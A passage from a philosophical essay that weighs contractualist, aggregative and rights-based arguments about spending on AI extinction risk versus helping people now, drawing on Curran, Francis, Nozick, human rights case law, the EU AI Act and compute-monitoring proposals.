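4. Everyone in the country shares the same fate, so each ex post complaint is equally weak.
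5. Complaints that weak are not relevant to a complaint of almost certain death, so the philanthropist must treat the ten.

Curran defends the last step with Voorhoeve's test of what people may do for themselves. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, and nobody else can help. Crossing carries a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him, but it would be wrong for him not to cross. Someone who has to accept a tiny risk to save another person can't demand that a rescuer protect her from that risk before saving that person. Curran adds that the philanthropist couldn't justify himself to the ten patients by pointing to others he expects to save, because he is almost certain that nobody would die as a result of his treating the ten.

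Curran concedes that people may have different intuitions about an abstract lottery with a small chance of death, but she gives more weight to how they treat everyday risks. A more serious doubt is that only Harry bears the risk in her example. If his crossing the road somehow exposed each of 100 million people to the same tiny risk, it would be much less clear that he should cross. Curran can reply that this intuition depends on adding up claims, which is what is in dispute. Her example supports the claim that each person's complaint is weak, but it can't show that 100 million such complaints should count for nothing.

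Curran argues against longtermism, but her argument doesn't depend on how we think about future people. She assumes for the sake of argument that they have the same complaints as living people, and the people at risk in her AI example are already alive.

### How large the risk is and how far a programme cuts it

Many people think the risk from AI is far higher than one in ten million. Curran replies that this doesn't affect her argument, because the strength of a complaint depends on how far a programme reduces the risk, whatever the initial risk. A programme that reduces a 50% risk to 49.99999% does no more for anyone than Safeguard does.

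Safeguard wins a one-by-one comparison only if it is worth more than 24 units to each person, which means cutting the chance of extinction by more than 24 percentage points. A partial aggregator who counts claims a tenth as strong as the strongest requires a cut of only 2.4 points. The table shows what share of the original risk Safeguard must remove in each case.

| Chance of extinction without Safeguard | Share removed to win one by one | Share removed if a tenth is relevant |
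|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | Impossible | 48% |
| 10% | Impossible | 24% |
| 25% | 96% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 48% | 4.8% |

The median answer in the 2022 survey of researchers was 5%, and Ord estimates 10% over a century. Even if all of Ord's risk fell within the lifetimes of people now alive, a programme that eliminated it would still rank below Remedy when individuals' claims are compared one by one.

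The verdict also changes abruptly at the relevance line. If Safeguard cut the risk by 2.4 percentage points, 8 billion claims of 2.4 units each would add up to about 267,000 times Remedy's total. If it cut the risk by 2.3 points, it would avert 184 million expected deaths, but the fund would still have to choose Remedy. Voorhoeve's view has a similar jump at 40 lost hours, but those losses are of working time.

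Curran allows that giving priority to the worse off might strengthen claims against a large risk, because people who face it can expect to be badly off. With the square root again, Remedy's gain counts for 2 per person. Under ex post priority, a death counts for 10, so Safeguard needs to cut the risk by just over 20 points. Under ex ante priority, it needs to eliminate a risk of more than 36%, since people who face a smaller risk are still well off in expectation. If the risk were 90%, however, a cut of about 17 points would be enough. Priority can therefore change the threshold considerably, but it does little to strengthen the case for programmes that reduce the risk by a small fraction of a point.

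### The volcano

Curran recognises that many readers will take her argument as a refutation of contractualism. In her counterexample, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project would protect everyone, but the same money could instead save Donald, a patient who lives far away. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. Each inhabitant's claim is discounted by 99.95% on either measure, so a contractualist has to help Donald. Most people think a government may protect the city, and Curran says the contractualist's conclusion is hard to accept.

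Her first reply is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. She imagines a choice between saving one person and holding a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100,000 people. The ticket saves 100 lives in expectation but almost certainly saves nobody, so an ex post contractualist saves the one. If the choice is instead between saving 5,000 people and holding a ticket in each of 5,000 such lotteries, each for a different group, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one ticket wins. The 100,000 people it would save have claims almost as strong as those of the 5,000, and there are far more of them.

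A programme to protect many places from floods, earthquakes and eruptions is very likely to prevent some harm, because disasters are bound to happen somewhere. Curran doubts that the same is true of work on catastrophic risk, because each project changes the odds so little. To have a 99% chance of averting a catastrophe, a fund would need about 46 million independent programmes as effective as Safeguard.

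She admits two problems with this reply. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worth considering, but the claims of the people it might save are 30% weaker than those of people who are certain to die, so it still loses when claims are compared one by one. Partial aggregation would help, because under it claims that strong are relevant even when weighed against a certain death. Second, a nearly useless project can be justified by adding it to a good programme. A legislature could put Safeguard in the same budget as earthquake-proof buildings and defend the whole package by the lives the buildings will save. The people who lost out on Remedy could not rebut this defence, because their claims are weaker than a claim to be saved from death.

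Curran also replies that the low odds have different sources. Engineers know that earthquake-proof design works and are unsure only whether an earthquake will come, so the chance that the design saves lives grows over a longer period. Work on the far future has poor odds because we have so little control over it, and a longer period doesn't improve them. This reply seems less convincing for AI. Some safety measures might be like earthquake-proof design, reliable if a dangerous system ever appeared. The budget case also stipulates that Safeguard removes the whole risk, as protecting the city does. And if the volcano had only one chance to erupt, a longer period wouldn't raise the odds that protecting the city saves lives, but few people would then think the government must save Donald.

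### Equal expected deaths

Steuwer finds the same difficulty by changing how deaths are distributed. In a sequence of cases mostly devised by Otsuka, a government must stop a comet that carries a deadly pathogen. One method will make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg. The other puts 40 million Californians at risk in one of four ways.

| Case | How Californians could die | Chance that the worst off dies | Expected deaths |
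|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | One person has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust fatal | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | A random wheel kills exactly one person | 1 | 1 |
| Guns | A separate random gun threatens each person | 0.63 | 1 |
| Gas | A gas kills everyone or, almost certainly, no one | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should want both to discount each complaint by the improbability of the harm and to treat risks alike if the expected loss of life is the same. He adds the case Gas to show that they can't do both. If they discount, every complaint against the gas is trivial and Bob keeps his leg. To treat Gas like Wheel, they would have to add up 40 million trivial complaints, and then they would have no reason not to add up the World Cup viewers' complaints against Jones.

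He thinks ex post contractualists should give up equal treatment. But they usually accuse the ex ante view of neglecting victims nobody can identify, and Gas leaves their own view open to a milder version of that charge.

Steuwer prefers a third view, on which a person has a full complaint if her fate is already settled when we act, whether or not we know who she is. The Californian with the genetic predisposition therefore has a full complaint, but the one whom the wheel will kill does not, because before it spins there is no particular person who is going to die. Frick thinks our ability to identify the victim matters. Steuwer replies that contractualism is about whether an act is justifiable to each person, which doesn't depend on our knowing who she is.

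His view would strengthen the claims of the pollutant's victims if their genes had already settled who would die. It doesn't seem to support the case for Safeguard, because nobody is uncertain about who would die in an extinction. Frick, Steuwer and the ex post contractualists disagree about the pollutant, but on all their views each of the 8 billion people has a very weak claim to Safeguard.

### Counting small risks of death as relevant

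In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) accepts partial aggregation but rejects Curran's conclusion. In his main case, there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all be killed, while 100 Texans face certain death. Saving the New Yorkers averts 800 expected deaths. The most popular ex ante and ex post views would treat the New Yorkers' claims as irrelevant and save the Texans, but Francis thinks we should save the New Yorkers.

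He objects that the ex ante view gives identified victims implausibly strong priority over statistical ones, and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. He argues that to avoid both objections, we must treat claims against small risks of a serious harm as relevant to claims against suffering it for certain. On his own view, "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance", the weight of a person's claim depends on her prospects, but whether it counts at all depends on the harm she might suffer.

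In the budget case, this gives each of the 8 billion a claim of 0.00001 units, which is relevant because her life is at stake. The claims add up to 80,000 units against Remedy's 72,000, so Safeguard wins by the same margin as on expected value. Partial aggregation of this kind would keep the 3,000 from being outweighed by people who want to save an hour, but not by people who want a slightly lower risk of death.

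Curran thinks a similar proposal, to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for risk, would make us absurdly cautious. Suppose a new flight path would greatly shorten many journeys but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. Under the proposal, a claim to save time is irrelevant compared with a claim to avoid death, so no number of passengers could justify the route.

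A partial aggregator could avoid this by excluding a claim only if it is much weaker than its competitor in both the harm at stake and the expected loss. Each passenger's saved time may well be worth more than the islander's expected loss, so it would count. Steuwer raises a different problem for anyone who treats tiny risks of death as relevant. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two dying people, but saving one of them requires an ambulance, which will impose a tiny risk of death on somebody in the street. If that risk is relevant, the rescuer has to save the other person, and it seems wrong for such a small risk to decide who lives.

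Risk also produces a cycle. The earlier example of a 27-second delay can be combined with a programme that saves 700 people from certain death.

| Choice | Tempting verdict | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, or sparing 8 billion people the delay | Spare them the delay, which is better for everyone in expectation | Ex post prioritarians |
| Safeguard, or saving the 700 | Safeguard, which averts 800 expected deaths | Curran's contractualists and partial aggregators |
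| Saving the 700, or sparing 8 billion people the delay | Save the 700 | Full aggregators |

Someone who accepts every verdict in the table prefers preventing the delay to Safeguard, Safeguard to saving the 700, and saving the 700 to preventing the delay. Horton also argues against partial aggregation using cases that combine risk with several decisions. A follower of Francis can reply that partial aggregators already accept cycles in what we ought to choose, as Tomlin does for cases without risk. Full aggregators avoid the cycle, but they have to let 700 people die to spare everyone else a delay of less than half a minute.

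### Malaria nets and AI risk

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies ex ante contractualism to charitable giving. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, who wrote the report, begin with Jones in the transmitter room, whose severe pain outweighs any number of small annoyances to other people, and argue that probabilities of harm work the same way. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Protecting the 200 would avert two expected deaths and protecting Amy only half of one, but Amy probably has the stronger claim. They conclude that contractualists should prefer bednets to work against extinction, because a bednet lowers somebody's risk of death far more than that work does.

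Fischer and his co-author concede that a large enough AI risk, together with a large enough reduction in it, would reverse the verdict for people alive now, but they doubt that most people believe in both. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities report roughly estimated how much a bednet lowers the risk of death, which can be compared with the earlier estimates for catastrophic risk. Malaria typically kills less than 0.3% of people a year where the foundation works, and a net lasts about two years, so a net lowers the average recipient's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

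| Programme | Fall in one person's risk of death (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A bednet | Up to 0.6 |
| $1 billion on AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions | 0.001 |
| $400 billion against three dangers, Shulman and Thornley's minimum | 0.055 |
| The same package, on the estimate they think better | 0.28 |

The claim to a bednet is stronger in every one-by-one comparison. If claims at least a tenth as strong are also relevant, the $400 billion package narrowly fails on the minimum estimate but easily succeeds on the better one, because billions of claims then count together. Claims to remedy are much harder to outweigh than claims to a bednet, since each beneficiary stands to gain 24 units, while a 0.28-point cut in risk is worth only 0.28 units per person.

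These estimates are several years old, but a newer, higher estimate of the risk would affect this comparison only if a programme were also estimated to reduce the risk by more. The same commenter points out that people who put the risk above 85% tend to be pessimistic about reducing it, and Fischer says he is pessimistic himself. The commenter also notes that some bednet recipients are at much higher risk than average. If people with weak immune systems have a 30% chance a year of catching malaria and half of those who catch it die, a net could lower their risk of dying by about 15 percentage points.

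The comparison also depends on how much money counts as one decision. Spending more on bednets mostly adds people with claims of the same strength, whereas spending more on AI safety strengthens the claims of the same 8 billion people. A donor with $100,000 can hardly reduce anyone's risk of extinction, but a government with hundreds of billions might reduce it substantially. Contractualists could therefore tell each donor to buy bednets but tell them as a group to fund AI safety. This is the volcano problem again, which arises for any large project funded by many small contributors.

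A claim can also be strong because the harm is worse than death. Fischer and his co-author think that cutting one person's risk of 50 years of torture followed by death from 0.02% to 0.01% could matter more than cutting another's risk of dying now from 20% to 10%. They doubt that this helps much with AI, because only the risk of AI failures that would cause such suffering is relevant.

Other commenters attacked ex ante contractualism itself. One imagined a patient, Mary, whose cure would cost every American $3, roughly the price of a bednet. Mary's near-certain death outweighs any bednet recipient's small risk, so an ex ante contractualist would cure her instead of buying about 330 million nets. Another imagined two missiles, one certain to kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other certain to kill 1,000 random people in large cities. If we can stop only one, the ex ante view implies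 that we should save Bob.

These cases damage the argument for bednets as well as the argument against AI safety, because nearly all the people whom bednets save are statistical victims too. Fischer calls the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", since he thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. He claims only that someone who takes contractualism at all seriously probably shouldn't spend everything on preventing extinction. Even this modest conclusion needs a further assumption about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. If a donor weighted each theory by her confidence in it and compared the stakes directly, the enormous expected value of preventing extinction might still lead her to spend all her money on it.

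## Rights as limits on trading present violations for lower catastrophe risk

The comparisons between Remedy and Safeguard have so far depended on how much each person stands to gain, how badly off she is, and how likely the gain is. They have left out what the fund would have to do to carry out its programme, which most people think also matters. If a programme saves lives by robbing or killing somebody, that person has a complaint however large the benefit.

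### Constraints and goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of this complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats a right as a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than a goal in itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, a killer is about to murder three people, and a bystander can stop him only by killing a fourth, innocent person. If her goal were to minimise murders, she should kill the fourth person. If the right not to be killed is a constraint, she must refuse, although three people will die. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers this contrast as a test. A theory has no constraint against a kind of act if it would have us commit one such act to prevent several more. Theories that contain constraints are called deontological.

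A variant of the budget case illustrates the difference in AI policy. Suppose Safeguard works only if its engineers train a monitoring system on the private records of Remedy's 3,000 people and force those people to label the data. Each of them loses 2 units of well-being as a result. Call this programme Coercive Safeguard. Its expected value is 80,000 − 6,000 = 74,000 units, which still exceeds Remedy's 72,000, so a planner who ranks options by total expected value will choose it.

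A planner who wanted to minimise rights violations might also choose Coercive Safeguard. If death in an AI catastrophe would violate the victim's rights, the planner would be committing 3,000 violations to prevent 800 expected ones. Weighted by seriousness, the expected total falls as long as killing someone is more than 3.75 times as serious as using her records and labour. Only a planner who treats the rights of the 3,000 as constraints has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on this ratio.

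### Violating a right, allowing a violation and spending elsewhere

People who complain that work on extinction sacrifices today's victims could have any of three acts in mind:

- The fund violates a right if it takes the 3,000 people's records and labour without their consent.
- The fund allows a violation if an AI company is misusing people's records and the fund could pay to stop it but doesn't.
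- The fund spends elsewhere if the injuries are in the past, somebody else caused them, and it pays for something other than relief.

A side constraint clearly forbids only the violation itself. On Nozick's account, people have a right not to be attacked, but they acquire a right to protection against attack only through a special arrangement such as a contract. The original Safeguard therefore breaks no constraint, even if Remedy would have been the better choice. Both programmes would be unjust under Nozick's theory if taxes paid for them, since even his minimal state doesn't tax anyone.

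Most people expect more from a government than Nozick does. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate threat to an identified person's life, but that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The duty to protect therefore competes with other uses of money in a way that the duty not to kill does not. A funder who prefers the original Safeguard may still wrong the 3,000 if she owed them protection or had injured them herself. Otherwise, rights give her a reason to change her mind only if carrying out Safeguard would wrong someone.

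### The argument against Coercive Safeguard

The case against the coercive version has four premises.

1. Taking people's private records and labour without their consent violates their rights.
2. These rights are constraints, so nobody may violate them even to prevent more or worse violations.
3. A fund that pays for Coercive Safeguard violates the rights itself, and does not merely allow someone else to.
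4. The stakes are not high enough to lift the constraint.

The constraint therefore rules out Coercive Safeguard, even though that option has the highest expected value. The fund still doesn't have to choose Remedy, because leaving the money unspent would respect the constraint equally well.

The first premise is much stronger for labour than for records. Hospitals and statistical offices often use personal records without asking each person, and many people accept this if the data stay secure. People can also waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a fight. If the 3,000 freely agreed to label data for a fee, the fund would not violate their rights, though very low pay would raise a separate question about who profits from their work.

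Nozick complicates the premise by suggesting that it is sometimes permissible to cross a person's boundaries without her consent, provided she is fully compensated. To make up for 2 units each, the fund would need to restore 6,000 units, which would take a twelfth of its budget at Remedy's rate. This would cover the loss but not the wrong of being used, and Nozick admits elsewhere in the book that a system of compensated boundary crossings still uses people as means.

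Critics of the second premise find constraints paradoxical because, if murder is so terrible, it seems we should commit one to prevent three. They assume that murder is wrong because its results are bad, and that these results add up across victims. Nozick rejects both assumptions by appealing to the separateness of persons.

This answers the charge of paradox well, but it doesn't fully establish the constraint. Even if adding up gains can't oblige me to sacrifice myself, a further argument is needed to show that others may never impose the sacrifice. The encyclopedia's entry describes Nozick's material for that argument as suggestive but not compelling. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "some" to "all". The separateness of persons may well show that people have a right to refuse some sacrifices for the general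 good, but that falls far short of establishing a right to refuse all of them.

The third premise is true if the fund designs the programme and orders the work. It is harder to apply if the fund also created the danger. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that several philosophers think we have a duty to violate a few rights now if we would otherwise violate more of them later. On this view, an AI company whose system might cause the catastrophe could be allowed to use the 3,000, while a government guarding against the same system would not be. It seems wrong for the company to gain this permission by creating the danger, which is some reason to think that constraints apply to each act separately.

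### The stakes-sensitivity argument

The fourth premise is the one that defenders of longtermism are most likely to attack. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who think more than outcomes matters should usually do what is best for the far future. They call this the stakes-sensitivity argument:

1. One ought to choose an option close to the best whenever a great deal of good is at stake, no serious side constraint forbids it, and any personal prerogatives against it are fairly minor.
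2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option close to the best.

A personal prerogative permits people to favour their own interests over the general good. In support of the first premise, they point out that few people accept Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life. Ordinary prerogatives also seem to lapse in wartime, when people may have to leave their families or risk their lives.

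Someone who refuses to add up small benefits could object that high stakes don't matter if no individual has much to gain. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His fighting makes almost no difference to any other individual's prospects, yet he may well have a duty to fight. They think the same can be true of voting, joining an important protest or cutting one's carbon emissions. But they concede in a footnote that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this might be a relevant difference. Remedy's beneficiaries are identified, so the answer is weaker against someone who prefers Remedy.

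The argument gives no support to Coercive Safeguard if the constraint against using the 3,000 is serious. The first premise covers only choices without serious constraints, and Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument would justify atrocities. They don't think the guillotine would be justified even if the French Revolution made the world more liberal in the long run, because something close to absolutism is much more plausible for such grave wrongs. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good, and that France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

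They do not say how to tell a serious constraint from a minor one. Forced labour is surely serious, but a version of the programme that only copied the 3,000 people's records might not be. In that case the verdict would depend on the stakes. If only people now alive count, Coercive Safeguard scores 2,000 units higher than Remedy, which hardly seems enough to override anyone's rights. If 10¹⁴ future lives also depend on it, the gap is about a billion units, which would probably be enough to override a minor constraint.

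### Where a threshold lies and what it measures

Threshold deontology holds that constraints bind until the stakes pass some high level. It is a compromise between strict deontology, which never permits certain acts, and judging acts only by their total consequences. D'Alessandro describes a related position, moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming are much stronger, but not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting. A moderate deontologist would not kill one person to save another, but might do so to save a million. Even Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

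No particular threshold seems better justified than one slightly higher or lower. If it is wrong to kill someone to save 1,000 people, it is hard to see why it would be right to do so to save 1,001. One way to reduce this problem is to treat the threshold as a weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* suggests that if a constraint against killing gives way only to save at least 1,000 people, we can model killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. The case for killing then grows steadily with the number of people saved, without a sudden change at the threshold.

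In the budget case, this means assigning each violation a disvalue beyond the 2 units of well-being that each person loses. If that disvalue is more than two-thirds of a unit, Remedy ranks above Coercive Safeguard. If it is more than about 25 units, a quarter of the value of a life, even leaving the money unspent ranks above Coercive Safeguard. The method gives clear answers, but it turns the constraint into a large negative term in a sum, which is what Nozick wanted to avoid.

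Risk creates a worse problem, because a threshold stated in lives could refer to expected or actual deaths. For example, a rule might let the fund violate the rights of the 3,000 only if doing so saves more than 1,000 lives.

| What the threshold measures | Coercive Safeguard's figure | May the fund use the 3,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths averted | 800 | No |
| Deaths if the catastrophe happened | 8 billion | Yes |
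| Deaths the programme will probably avert | 0 | No |

If expected deaths count, the answer changes once the chance of catastrophe reaches 1.25 in ten million, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely. If the possible death toll counts regardless of its probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is enough to lift the constraint, so anyone who could describe a remote route to extinction could override almost any right. But if the threshold counts only deaths that the programme will probably avert, the fund couldn't use 3,000 people's records even for a 40% chance of saving everyone on Earth, which is very hard to accept.

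A threshold deontologist should probably require both a large loss and a substantial probability. Greaves and MacAskill seem to favor this when they say that expected benefit alone doesn't justify violating a serious constraint. Requiring both clearly rules out Coercive Safeguard, but it also means defending two cut-offs instead of one and explaining why a much larger loss could never offset a slightly lower probability.

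### When the violation is itself uncertain

In Coercive Safeguard, the violation is certain and the benefit is improbable, but in real programmes the violation is often uncertain too. The original Safeguard might hire a contractor who secretly coerces data workers, and Remedy might leak its beneficiaries' medical records. This is awkward for anyone who thinks rights are absolute, because they must say how probable a violation has to be before the act is forbidden. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. If any chance of a violation is enough, almost everything is forbidden, and if certainty is required, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer is to forbid acts whose probability of violating a right is above some threshold.

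Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for the threshold answer. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Your moral theory permits shooting a skier who means to kill but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and the theory lets you accept up to a 10% risk of shooting an innocent person. You may then shoot either skier, considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so you may not shoot both. The theory would therefore forbid killing both with a single bullet but allow you to kill them with two separate shots.

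Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice. If a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000, each conviction looks safe. But a million convictions at that level of risk would punish about 100 innocent people, so an absolute ban on punishing the innocent may forbid the whole system.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each person's risk separately. This permits shooting both skiers, and it permits courts, since no particular defendant faces a large risk. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in several ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10%, the proposal forbids the shooting but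 allows the bombing, because each inhabitant has only a 10% risk of death. A rule that ignores how many people share a risk is especially unsuitable for AI systems that expose millions of people to small risks.

Tarsney tries to show that a probability threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house then. An absolutist thinks keeping a binding promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is at least one-half, painting stochastically dominates going to the game, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some. Choosing a dominated option is very hard to justify.

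The argument gives a principled threshold of one-half in the simplest cases, but that is very lenient for serious wrongs. If the same reasoning were the only restriction on killing, it would not rule out an act with a 49% chance of shooting an innocent person. An absolutist would need some further reason to be more cautious.

Other repairs change how much a possible violation counts. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This lets absolutists drive to work but again raises the question of how small is small enough. Another option is to cap the value of saving lives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Certain killing of an innocent person is then never permissible, but a risk of up to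 10% of killing one may be, if enough lives are at stake.

Under this repair, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving everyone is worth at most 0.00001 on this scale, whether 8 billion lives or 10¹⁴ depend on it. It could therefore justify at most a one-in-100-million chance of killing an innocent person. A constraint of this kind would almost always block a harmful programme whose only benefit was a tiny cut in extinction risk. Many people would welcome that, but the constraint also treats saving a billion more lives as worth next to nothing once enough others are safe.

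Huemer recommends giving up absolutism. If a violation that is certain to occur gives us a reason of weight W against an act, a violation with probability p gives us a reason of weight p × W. This avoids the paradoxes and still allows W to be very large. It also helps with forced choices, which D'Alessandro thinks a simple threshold handles badly. If an AI system had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, the threshold would forbid both options and give it no reason to prefer the thousand deaths.

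### Absolute and qualified rights in law

Legal systems use both constraints and balancing. The European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes absolute rights, which no public interest can override, from qualified rights, which a state may restrict if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, also contains both kinds of rule.

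| Legal rule | What can justify an exception |
|---|---|
| Ban on torture and inhuman treatment (Convention, Article 3) | Nothing, even in war |
| Ban on forced labour (Convention, Article 4) | Nothing in ordinary times, but the definition leaves out service in an emergency that threatens the community |
| Respect for private life, including personal records (Convention, Article 8) | A lawful measure that is necessary and proportionate |
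| Ban on AI that builds face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images (AI Act, Article 5) | No exception in Article 5 |
| Ban on live face recognition by police in public places (AI Act, Article 5) | A short list of purposes, if use is strictly necessary and properly authorised |

The ban on inhuman treatment is the clearest constraint. In 2002, German police threatened to inflict severe pain on Magnus Gäfgen, who had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy, because they believed the child might still be alive. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the officers were trying to save a life but still found that the threat violated Article 3. The boy was already dead when the police made the threat, so the case also shows how uncertain the benefit of such a violation can be.

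The same court has had to decide how an absolute right applies to risk. When Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi, a terrorism suspect, to Tunisia, the British government argued that the chance of his being tortured there should be weighed against the danger he posed. In 2008 the court rejected this argument and held that a state may not deport anyone who faces a real risk of such treatment, however dangerous he is. This is a threshold of the kind Huemer describes. "Real risk" is no more precise than the philosophers' versions, but judges can apply it case by case without naming a percentage.

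Records receive weaker protection. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the court ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people it had not convicted. It weighed the intrusion against the public interest in solving crimes, so a more limited scheme might have been lawful. A government that took the 3,000 people's records for Coercive Safeguard would need to show that the programme needed them and that a less intrusive method would not work. The tiny chance of benefit would count against the government, but a greater chance could change the result.

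Article 5 of the AI Act leaves less room for such arguments. A company cannot defend a banned practice by showing that its benefits exceed its harms, and it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the definitions of some banned practices take proportionality or harm into account. One test for unlawful social scoring is whether the resulting treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, and the ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore put Coercive Safeguard outside Article 5 by running it solely as a national security programme, but it would still have duties under the Convention.

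The Convention's rule on labour is the nearest legal equivalent to threshold deontology. A state may require people to help during a flood or an epidemic because the danger to the community is already present. Forcing 3,000 people to label data to guard against a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster would be much harder to defend, even if the expected deaths were the same as in the flood.

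## Which means of preventing catastrophe rights rule out

Forced labour is an unusually clear wrong, and most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would burden people much less. They would put inspectors in data centres, forbid scientists to publish some papers, or make patients wait longer for cures. Even if preventing the catastrophe is a good end, someone has to justify these burdens to the people who bear them.

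### Four tests

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war apply four tests to harm done in the name of protection, and human rights courts apply similar versions of most of them.

- Necessity: no less harmful measure would work about as well. A measure that achieves nothing also fails, because it harms people for no gain.
- Proportionality: the harm to those who bear the measure is not excessive beside the harm it prevents.
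- Liability: the person harmed has lost some of her protection, usually because she is responsible for the threat.
- Lawful authority: whoever acts has the standing to do so, under rules that people could have known in advance.

Liability is a test used mainly by philosophers. It affects how much harm is proportionate, since a defender may do far more to an attacker than to a bystander. Jeff McMahan, whose account is probably the best known, thinks a person can become liable without intending harm, as when a careful driver loses control of her car and it veers toward a pedestrian. His view matters for AI because few developers want to hurt anyone. Minor burdens don't require liability. For example, airports search every passenger, though nearly all are innocent.

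The number of deaths in an extinction distorts the proportionality test. Lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point prevents 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, so a planner who measured proportionality by expected deaths would approve almost any measure she believed effective. The limits on what she could do would then come mostly from the other three tests.

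| Measure | Who bears the burden | Did they create the risk? | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and audits | AI developers | Largely | Necessity |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Owners of AI chips and their customers | A few of them | Proportionality, as the threshold falls |
| Limits on publishing research | Researchers and their readers | Some, each by a little | Lawful authority |
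| A pause in development | Patients waiting for cures | No | Proportionality |
| General surveillance | Everyone | Almost nobody | Necessity |
| Force against a data centre | Staff, customers and people nearby | Some of the staff | Lawful authority |

### Licensing and audits

The companies that build the systems bear the burden of licences and audits, losing money, time and some secrecy. Two recent laws regulate developers without requiring them to get permission before they start training. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large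 developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a treaty that goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

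The difficulty is showing that the restriction is necessary. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it, so they use computing power as a proxy, which also catches harmless work. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 high-end chips, and models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. Their developers could fairly ask why a duty to report would not be enough. Scher and colleagues give a good reason for continued monitoring: better algorithms make the same amount of computing more dangerous each year. It is less clear that this justifies a veto, which would require a developer in Brazil to get the consent of two foreign governments that she cannot vote out.

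### Monitoring large computing clusters

The same draft covers any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these chips into declared facilities, where inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements could show whether anyone was training a banned model. Most of the people affected have done nothing dangerous. A hospital might rent such chips to read scans, and its patients have an interest in keeping their scans private.

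At this scale the burden seems proportionate. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and a government that seized chips could compensate their owners. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a gentler alternative, in which whoever holds the hardware would report its computing totals to a national and an international agency, and the hardware would later report automatically. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring. If so, on-site inspectors are necessary for now, but they will no longer be justified once the technology improves.

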